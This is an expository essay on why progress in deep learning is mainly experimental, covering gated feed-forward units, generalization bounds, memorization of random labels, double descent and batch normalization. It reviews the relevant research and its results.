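# Why Progress in Deep Learning Is Mostly Empirical

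## How networks are trained, and what a theory of them would do

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Current language models, image generators and speech recognisers all use it. Engineers have found most of their methods by experiment. They change something in the network or its training, measure whether the result improves, and keep the change if it does. Mathematicians, statisticians and physicists have worked on theories of these networks for decades, with some practical effect, but engineers have seldom been able to use mathematics to work out in advance what to do. The researcher Yarin Gal complained of this in a blog post, *The Science of Deep Learning* (2015), and compared the field's way of working to making fire by rubbing sticks together. Someone can get a hotter fire by trying different kinds of wood without knowing why rubbing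 sticks makes fire.

### How training works

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be an image or a stretch of text, the output is a prediction, and θ stands for the parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has many billions of them. The function is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to every number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear function between the matrices, the whole chain would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

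Training needs a set of examples with known right answers, and a loss, the number that training tries to make small. The loss averages a penalty ℓ over the n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the right answer for input xᵢ. For a language model, the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0 when that probability is 1, and 0.69 when it is one half.

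Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Starting from random values, every step moves all the parameters a short way downhill:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose there is a single parameter θ and the loss is L = θ². The slope is 2θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, θ shrinks by a fifth at each step and approaches the minimum at zero. With η = 1.1, each step multiplies θ by −1.2, so θ overshoots the minimum and lands further from it each time, and the loss grows without limit. Simple algebra gives the threshold in this example, η = 1. In a large network, the curvature differs between directions and changes during training, so engineers usually find a good learning rate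 by trying several.

The learning rate is one of many hyperparameters, the settings that someone must choose before training starts. Others are the number of layers, the width (the number of units in a layer), and the batch size (the number of examples used for each gradient estimate). Each estimate uses only a batch of examples because using the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation.

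Researchers want a network to generalize well, which means doing well on data it has not seen. A low loss on the training examples is not enough, because the network can memorize them, so researchers also measure its error on data held back from training. The generalization gap is this test error minus the training error. A change to the network can lower test error by helping it fit the training data or by narrowing the gap, and finding out which often takes a separate experiment.

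Large language models are typically transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which applies the same small network to the numbers at each position. The models are pretrained by gradient descent on the next-token loss over a very large body of text.

### Why the outcome is hard to derive

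The people who run this procedure can observe all of it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce a deep learning system to four ingredients (architecture, data, task and learning rule) and point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training. Few sciences allow this much access. A biologist has to infer the rules of a cell from observations, whereas an engineer wrote the rule a network learns by. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a physicist's equations model a material object and may misdescribe it, while a neural network is itself a piece of mathematics and code.

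Even with the update rule and the data for a planned language model, nobody can work out what it will be able to do without training it. Simon and colleagues attribute this to complexity rather than opacity. Nguyen lists several reasons. A network has millions to trillions of parameters, and its function nests one nonlinear step inside another many times. The loss surface is not a single bowl like θ², so arguments that rely on a single lowest point do not apply. Real data are too messy to satisfy the clean assumptions that mathematical proofs need. Each training step also changes the slopes that every later step will use, so the effect of a small choice at the start passes through hundreds of thousands of updates before anyone sees the result.

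### Three things that go by the name of theory

Physicists faced a similar difficulty with gases and avoided it by not trying to describe individual molecules. Whether a comparable approach works for networks depends on what one wants from a theory, and "theory" in deep learning can mean at least three kinds of result.

One is the worst-case guarantee, a theorem that some quantity cannot exceed a certain value for any dataset its assumptions allow. The best-known examples are generalization bounds, which cap test error using training error and a measure of the model's complexity. Because the theorem has to cover the most awkward dataset allowed, the cap may be far too pessimistic for photographs or English prose. A successful guarantee would have assumptions that hold for networks people actually train and a cap low enough to be informative. Theorists call a bound vacuous if it is true but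 uninformative, such as "error is at most 100%." The review *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) concluded that worst-case bounds could not explain deep learning's success. It also noted that most learning problems are NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Gradient descent nevertheless does well on the instances that matter. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still find that such guarantees often fail to explain how large networks behave in practice. Nguyen, however, credits even loose bounds with helping to explain why networks tend to generalize better when they train on more data.

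An average-case prediction gives a usable number but no certainty. The theorist assumes typical data and a typical random starting point, makes approximations that seem reasonable, computes what should happen, and checks it against an experiment. The ideal gas law works this way, and in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) argues that fast-changing algorithms call for "physics-like" theories of this sort. The prediction succeeds if it is written down before the run and the measurement comes close to it, preferably on a network that somebody would want to use. Huang and Deng also ask for an explicit statement of where the approximation holds, since without one it is hard to refute.

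Another kind of explanation addresses why a network component already in use improves results. This kind is the easiest to produce and the hardest to judge. Nguyen observes that several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the results. A good explanation should lead to predictions that nobody has tested yet, such as a setting in which the component stops helping or a modified version that works better, and those predictions should prove correct.

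### Gated units, a change adopted by measurement

Simon and colleagues write that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". This is a judgement rather than a count of design decisions, but it carries some weight because the fourteen researchers argue in the same paper that a theory is coming. "Empirical" in this field means that engineers compare two runs that are as alike as they can make them except for one change, and adopt the change if it lowers the loss or raises test scores, even if nobody knows why it worked.

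The feed-forward block of the transformer is a clear example. The block usually multiplies its input x by a matrix, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix: ReLU(xW)W₂. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of this with a gated linear unit, which computes two matrix products from the same input, usually applies an activation function to one of them, and multiplies the two together number by number, so that one scales the other up or down. The variant SwiGLU uses the activation function Swish, x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Swish was also found empirically. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, had a computer search through candidate formulas and test them.

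A gated block has three matrices where the ordinary one has two, so comparing them at the same inner dimension would have favoured the gated block. Shazeer cut its inner dimension from 3,072 to 2,048, which gave both versions the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. He then trained each to fill in missing segments of web text. The loss on held-out text was as follows (⊗ means number-by-number multiplication, and GELU is a smoother variant of ReLU).

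| Unit | First half of the block | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(xW) | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(xW) | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | Swish(xW) | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| GLU | sigmoid(xW) ⊗ xV | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | xW ⊗ xV | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(xW) ⊗ xV | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(xW) ⊗ xV | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(xW) ⊗ xV | 1.942 | 1.633 |

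Shazeer repeated the short runs to see how much results vary by chance, and the spread was at most 0.010, against a gap of 0.053 between ReLU and SwiGLU. The effect is therefore real but small. At the end of the long runs, SwiGLU raised the probability that the model typically gives to the right token from about 18.7% to 19.5%. The results would also have been hard to predict. Without a gate, Swish finished slightly behind ReLU, so anyone screening ungated activation functions might well have rejected it. The bilinear unit has no activation function, yet it beat every ungated version. Scores on downstream tasks were noisier. The average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 72.76 with ReLU to 74.56 with SwiGLU, but on a question-answering test the improvement was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

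The paper's conclusion doesn't explain any of this. Shazeer writes of the new units, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

Other teams then ran their own comparisons and did not all make the same choice. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reports an average score of 42.95 for SwiGLU and 42.79 for GELU. Its team kept GELU because SwiGLU ran more slowly, and later traced the slowdown mainly to a layer size that divided badly across the graphics chips. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers adopted SwiGLU "to improve the performance" and gave no further explanation. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports no clear benefit from SwiGLU in its own test. Its team also worried about memory and rejected SwiGLU, but acknowledged that it might have needed its own hyperparameters. Each team weighed a measured benefit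 against a measured cost without relying on a theorem.

According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making language models run faster, gated units have nevertheless largely superseded plain ReLU and GELU, and SwiGLU is the most widely used of them. However, Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to model architectures, notes that Google's Gemma models keep GELU as their activation function and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 models use a squared ReLU with no gate. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in a modified version of the Nemotron-3 design at six sizes, from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size, by 0.42% on the training data at the smallest and 0.99% at the largest. It ran up to 5% slower, but they estimated that it would still save 15–20% overall, and recommended it.

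Researchers are still proposing explanations of why the gate helps, years after most builders decided to use it. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the benefit to faster training. They study a two-layer network in an idealised regime where training reduces to a linear problem. The number of training steps needed then depends on a condition number, which measures how unevenly gradient descent makes progress in different directions. They show that, for random inputs with d dimensions, a gate lowers the condition number by a factor of about d. In experiments on GPT-2 and an image model, gated and ungated versions with the same training loss had roughly the same generalization gap, which is consistent with the idea that the gate mainly helps the network fit its training data.

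Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, looks instead at what the unit can represent. A ReLU network approximates a curve with straight pieces. Multiplying two linear branches gives a quadratic, so a gated network can use curved pieces. For a smooth curve in one dimension, the gated network's error should therefore fall as 1/n³ with n units, compared with 1/n² for the ReLU network. Queiruga measured exponents of 3.08 for the gated network and 2.13 for the ReLU network. The same reasoning suggested a new unit with a third branch and an exponent of 4. The measured exponent was about 3.5, still better than the gated network's. On a dataset of California house prices, however, gated and ungated networks improved at the same slow rate, and Queiruga warns that the effect may not dominate in large models.

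The two accounts could both be right. Queiruga's suggests that the advantage should grow with the size of the network, and in Loshchilov and Ginsburg's runs it did. But their larger models also trained on far more text, from 88 billion tokens for the smallest model to a trillion for the largest, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the advantage came from better representation and how much from faster training.

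## Guarantees on test error, and the experiments that contradicted them

Lyu and colleagues kept some data back for testing, so they could compare the generalization gaps of gated and ungated networks. Statistical learning theory, which goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1971, tries to put an upper limit on this gap using only the training data and the model.

### How a generalization bound works

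If someone chooses a single function h before looking at any data, its average error on n independent examples will probably be close to its true error, for the same reason that a large opinion poll comes close to the opinion of the whole country. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). With 50,000 examples and t = 0.01, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

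A trained network is a different case, because training picked it for doing well on those same examples. Anyone who tries enough functions will find one that looks good by luck. The usual remedy is to require the measurement to be accurate for every function that training could have picked. Theorists call this collection the hypothesis class. For a network, it contains one function for each setting of the parameters. If there are N functions, the chance that at least one of them misleads is at most N times the chance for a single function. Setting N·exp(−2nt²) equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives

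test error ≤ training error + √((log N + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every function in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. In most classical bounds, test error is at most training error plus roughly the square root of the ratio of complexity to sample size.

Here the complexity is log N. If the parameters can be any real numbers, N is infinite and theorists need another measure. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size d of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways, using two labels. The extra term then grows as √(d log n / n). Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can follow pure noise. Flip a coin for each training input to get random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function that matches them best, and average over many rounds of flips:

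R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A value near 0 means no function in the class matches the coin flips much better than chance, and a value of 1 means some function matches them perfectly however they land. The bound is the training error plus 2R, plus a small term that depends on δ.

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. A modest network for it might have 1.65 million parameters. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they allow 2 to the power of 52.8 million settings, so log N is about 36.6 million and the extra term is √(36.6 million / 100,000), or about 19. The theorem therefore bounds test error at about 1,900%, which is vacuous because error can't exceed 100%. To bring the extra term down to 10 percentage points, the network could have only about 45 parameters. The VC bound is no better. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous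 Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the VC bound vacuous.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether the classical measures were the right kind of measure but merely loose. They replaced every training label with one chosen at random, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so a network could fit the training data only by memorizing it. They trained standard image networks on both the random and the true labels, using the same hyperparameters. The results below are for networks trained without explicit regularization,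 meaning the techniques that engineers add to discourage memorization.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, 3 hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, 1 hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
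| Inception v3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, so the last network memorized over a million arbitrary labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

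Regularization did not change these results much. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero), dropout (which switches off random units during training), and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the images). Turning off weight decay and augmentation lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points. On ImageNet the drop was 18 points, but augmentation alone recovered 13 of them. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels with both dropout and weight decay on. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

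The true-label and random-label runs had the same architecture, number of parameters, optimizer and hyperparameters, but the small Inception network's generalization gap was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels. A bound calculated only from what the two runs share must be the same for both. It must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain a gap of 14. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations, at least when applied to the whole class of networks. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one training example could change the trained model's predictions, whatever the labels are.

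The theorems remain true, but the experiment contradicts the idea that they explain the performance of real networks. It does not rule out explanations based on a measure that could differ between the two runs, such as one calculated from the weights after training.

### Bounds that use the trained weights

Theorists turned to measures of that kind. They hoped that a network trained on true labels would end up with smaller weights, or more confident predictions, than one that had memorized noise. Two well-known bounds, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) and by Neyshabur and colleagues (2018), count a training example as correct only if the score of the right class beats every other score by a margin γ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the extra term in the second is about

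(B k √h / (γ√n)) × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_k‖ × (distance from initialization)

where B is the largest length of an input, k the number of layers and h the width. The norm ‖W‖ is the most that a layer's matrix can stretch a vector, and the last factor measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting values. The first bound differs mainly in how it measures that distance.

A useful bound should shrink as the training set grows, at about the same rate as the error. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with different amounts of data, stopping each time the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a margin of 10. Test error fell as n^−0.43, but the two bounds grew at a rate of at least n^0.68. Between 128 and 32,768 images, these exponents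 imply that the error fell about elevenfold while the bounds grew about fortyfold. The bounds grew despite the √n in the denominator because the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of the norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The old parameter-counting bounds are huge, but they fall as the data increases.

Those networks were updated after every image. With batches of 32, the bounds fell as n^−0.23, while test error fell as n^−0.44. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, the bounds were almost flat. So the growth of the bounds depends on the training settings, but the bounds did not shrink as fast as the error in any of the plotted settings.

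Nagarajan and Kolter then built an example in which no measure of the weights, however clever, can make the approach work. Each input has a few signal coordinates and many more noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n and n is the number of training examples, so the signal determines the label. The noise part z is random, independent of the label, and has a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, adding y times the input to its weights. After all n examples, its signal weights are 2nu and its noise weights are the sum of all the yᵢzᵢ.

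The classifier is right when y times its output is positive. The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n/n = 4. The noise contribution depends on the input:

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 | right |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

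The classifier's weights include the noise from each training example. Noise in a new example barely affects the output, because random vectors in very many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. The classifier therefore does well on fresh data, but it gets every example wrong in S′, a dataset made by reversing all the noise in its training set S.

Nobody would encounter S′ in practice, but its existence makes a uniform convergence bound useless. Noise and reversed noise are equally probable, so S′ is as typical a sample as S. A uniform bound has to hold for every classifier the algorithm might produce, on every sample except a small fraction set aside in advance. Nearly every sample has a reversed partner, so avoiding both members of a pair would mean setting aside at least half of all samples, and the theorem allows at most a quarter. Some classifier with almost no test error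 therefore has 100% error on a sample that was not set aside, and the bound has to be nearly 100% too. This is true even if the hypothesis class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces and that generalize well.

A neural network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes of points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which again gives a dataset as typical as the original. The network misclassified all of it. In plots, its decision boundary bulged around the training points and ran fairly cleanly between the spheres elsewhere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple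 overall but has many tiny fluctuations, which add little error on new data but prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound.

The proof covers two-sided uniform convergence, which limits the gap in both directions, in these settings. On S′, the measured error is far above the true error, but a cap on test error only has to rule out the opposite case. The proof might not apply to a purely one-sided bound, though Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no easy way to get one. They also leave open training with explicit regularization, and stability measures weaker than the one Zhang and colleagues ruled out. The result is compatible with the classical theorem that links uniform convergence to learnability because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still be unable to explain one algorithm on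 one distribution.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) showed that uniform convergence can still provide part of a guarantee on test error. It compares the trained predictor with a surrogate, a similar predictor without the detail that causes trouble. For linear regression, the surrogate is what training would have produced if the labels had contained no noise. Uniform convergence holds for the surrogates, and a separate calculation covers the difference between the surrogate and the real predictor. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information was enough to produce a suitable surrogate. The method requires knowing which detail to remove, and nobody has a formula for that for a large trained network.

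### The U-shaped curve and double descent

The classical bounds matched the textbook view that test error should fall and then rise as a model grows. A model that is too simple misses real patterns, and one that is too flexible fits the noise in its training sample. In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat used this trade-off to argue that the neural networks of the time were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception, and that designers would have to build in important properties by hand. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on the history, calls the three researchers completely wrong in hindsight.

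Belkin and colleagues (2019) drew attention to a different curve, called double descent, and Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) studied it in deep networks. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the model first fits its training data perfectly, and then falls again. If complexity means the number of parameters, a bound that grows with complexity predicts the rise but not the second fall.

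Linear regression shows how the second fall can happen. Suppose there are n data points and p parameters. When p equals n, generally exactly one setting of the parameters fits every point, and it has to reproduce all the noise in the labels, even if that requires extreme weights. When p is larger than n, infinitely many settings fit. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent starting from zero picks the one with the smallest norm. As p grows further, the fit can spread over more parameters, and the data firmly determine fewer directions in parameter space. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) finds the same pattern in a linear model and in ResNet-18, an image network, trained at increasing widths. In both, the number of firmly determined directions rises until the model fits the data perfectly, then falls along with the test error.

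Wilson also traces double descent, including its appearance in simple models, back at least to a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues. A small norm does not fully explain low test error, however. Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing MNIST images raised the norm of the smallest-norm solution from about 220 to 390 but lowered test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### Bounds that are not vacuous

In the bounds that count functions or parameters, the penalty is the same for every function in the class. An alternative, also decades old, starts by giving each function h a probability P(h) before anyone looks at the data. Each function then gets a share P(h)δ of the total failure probability. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

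test error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound now depends on the probability P gave the chosen function in advance, rather than on the size of the class, and P can favour simple functions. A common choice of P assigns a probability of about 2^−b to a function that compresses to b bits, so the penalty depends on the function's compressed size. If P is a poor guess, the bound is still valid but looser.

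This version gives different bounds for true and random labels. A network that has memorized random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contains at least 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000, bits of information, however well one compresses it. The extra term is then about 107%, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network with 90% test error. A network that has learned real patterns may be much more compressible.

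PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single function to a probability distribution Q over the weights. The penalty becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P, the distribution chosen in advance. It stays small if a large region of weight space works about equally well. Dziugaite and Roy started from a trained network and used gradient descent to search for a broad Q that made the bound as low as possible. On a two-class version of MNIST, they bounded test error at 16–22% for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. These were the first informative bounds for such networks. Held-out data gave a bound of about 3%. The PAC-Bayes bound also applied to a network that draws its weights at random from Q for every prediction, not to the original trained network. Wilson reports that by 2022 Sanae Lotfi and others had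 bounded the test error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%.

Language models posed two further problems. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dealt with the first by treating whole documents as the examples, and with the second by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. They also trained the models from the start in a form with very few adjustable numbers, so that the trained models would compress to small files. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, the largest of which had more than 800 million parameters, and larger models got better bounds. But some of the same researchers conceded in a later paper that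 the extreme compression needed severely weakens the model.

That paper, by Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, uses ordinary language models and only rounds their parameters to a few bits each. It builds on the method of *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), which counts individual tokens as the data points. The complexity is the number of parameters per training token, times the bits per parameter, times log 2. With the compute-optimal ratio of about one parameter per 20 tokens and 3 bits each, that comes to about 1/9. Finzi and colleagues give typical sizes for the terms of the bound, in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural):

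| Term | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Complexity × loss of random guessing (about 11) | 1.22 |
| Cost of mixing in uniform guesses | 0.47 |
| Extra loss from rounding the parameters | 0.10 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss is around 2, so the bound guarantees a test loss of at most about 3.8, far below the 11 of random guessing. This means the model typically gives the right token a probability of at least about 2%, compared with 13.5% in training and 0.002% for guessing. The bound covers new next tokens after the contexts in the training data, not entirely new documents.

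Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. The bound improved with model size, but its two largest terms did not shrink when the number of bits per parameter was fixed, so the case that larger models generalize better also relies on a second argument. They used the training curves to estimate how much information a model could have absorbed from its data, and found that this grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. The bounds based on this estimate are looser than the first at Pythia's sizes but improve faster as models grow.

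### Whether the old theory was enough

Wilson argues from results like these that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." Wilson's first example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that gets stronger for higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve and pure noise with an erratic one, just as a network can both learn and memorize. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that long predates deep learning, also fits CIFAR-10 images with partly random labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. Wilson argues that a very flexible model can generalize if it has a mild preference for simple solutions, and that bounds based on compressed size express this formally. Zhang and colleagues had written that no one had found a precise measure by which such large networks are simple, and Wilson offers compressed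 size as that measure.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wilson accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain these results, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not rule out measures that depend on the trained network. It is harder to explain where the preference for simplicity comes from. In the polynomial, it comes from a penalty that someone wrote, but nobody wrote it into neural networks. Wilson calls the reason why larger networks seem to have more of it "a fascinating open question". One suggestion is that solutions that generalize take up far more of the weight space than solutions that overfit. In support, Wilson cites experiments in which drawing random weights until the training loss was low enough gave networks that generalized about as well as trained ones. Finzi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they can show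 that a model's complexity is low, but not why.

Nagarajan and Kolter also show that even PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples. They suggest that the successful bounds may work because compressing a network, or randomizing its weights, removes the small fluctuations. If so, those bounds explain why the modified network generalizes, but explaining why the original does takes a further argument. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) set out to bound the test error of networks exactly as trained.

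### What a non-vacuous bound is good for

A generalization bound is a poor way to find out a network's test error. Testing the network on 10,000 images kept back from training gives the error to within about 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, by the same Hoeffding inequality and without any measure of complexity. To be useful, a bound has to explain something or guide a decision.

Bounds based on compression connect generalization to a measurable quantity and distinguish networks that learn from networks that memorize. Wilson reports that they also follow the second fall in test error in double descent, where larger models fit the training data equally well but compress further. These bounds explain generalization only partially, because compressibility is itself measured after training.

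These bounds offer little guidance for design. In Shazeer's long runs, replacing ReLU with SwiGLU lowered the loss by 0.041, while the slack in Finzi and colleagues' typical bound is about 1.8, more than forty times as large. Finzi and colleagues say that probably no bound can be both sensitive enough to capture such small differences between architectures and short enough to write down. They say they aim to improve understanding rather than to change how people train models. Bounds also have less to improve in language models, which usually see each piece of text only once or a few times and so have a tiny generalization gap compared with the rest of the loss. Most design choices therefore affect the loss through how well the model fits its training data, which these theorems take as given.

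A complexity measure could still be useful without giving a tight bound on test error, if it reliably ranked networks by their test error. Experimenters can check this by training many networks and seeing whether those with higher values of the measure also have higher test error.

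## Popular explanations put to controlled tests

A ranking of this kind can show that a complexity measure correlates with test error, but not that one causes the other. Experimenters learn more by changing only the supposed cause. Batch normalization, a default part of most deep networks by 2018, is a good example because the usual explanation of why it worked led to a directly testable prediction.

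### Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* to fix a problem they called internal covariate shift. A deep layer takes its inputs from earlier layers, whose parameters change at every training step, so the distribution of those inputs keeps changing and the layer has to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that this slows training, especially with activation functions such as the sigmoid, which is nearly flat for large inputs. A shift can push a unit into the flat region, where the slope is close to zero and gradient descent barely changes the parameters that feed into it.

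Their remedy takes the values x of one unit across the current batch, subtracts the batch mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),  y = γx̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the other parameters, so the network can undo the normalization if that lowers the loss. Ioffe and Szegedy added the method to an Inception network and counted the training steps it needed to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

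| Network | Steps to 72.2% | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

At five times the learning rate, the parameters of the original network grew until they overflowed. With sigmoid activations, the normalized network reached 69.8% accuracy, while the original never did better than guessing.

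The evidence for the explanation was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small sigmoid network on handwritten digits, with and without normalization, and plotted the inputs to one typical unit. With normalization, those inputs drifted far less and the network trained faster, but the comparison could not show that the steadier inputs caused the faster training.

If batch normalization helped by keeping each layer's inputs steady, making those inputs unsteady again should remove the benefit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained a VGG network, an older image architecture, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added just after the normalization. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than 1, and its distribution changed at every step. Later layers therefore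 received less stable inputs than in the network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one, and much better than the plain one. With the same amount of noise, the plain network could not train at all.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much updates to earlier layers disturb a later layer's learning, which could matter more than changes in the mean and variance of its inputs. They computed each layer's gradient before and after updating the layers below it, and took the difference as the shift. Normalized networks had about as much shift as plain ones, or more. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the plain version had almost no shift throughout training. In the normalized version the two gradients were nearly uncorrelated, yet it trained far better.

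Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer step, which allows a higher learning rate. They proved a version of this for a single layer. Let g be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to one unit's m outputs in a batch, and ĝ the same list once normalization is added. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × ( ‖g‖² − (Σ gᵢ)²/m − (Σ gᵢx̂ᵢ)²/m )

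The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would move all m outputs by the same amount or stretch them about their mean. Normalization would cancel both changes, so neither can affect the loss. In the VGG network, the gradient changed much less along its own direction with normalization than without it, and the difference was nearly a factor of 100 early in training.

Unlike the older account, this one also predicted that other ways of rescaling a unit's outputs would help if they smoothed the surface, even if they didn't keep the distribution stable. In the experiments, methods such as rescaling by the average absolute value or the largest value smoothed the surface, and networks using them trained about as well as those with batch normalization, although the inputs to later layers shifted more than in a plain network.

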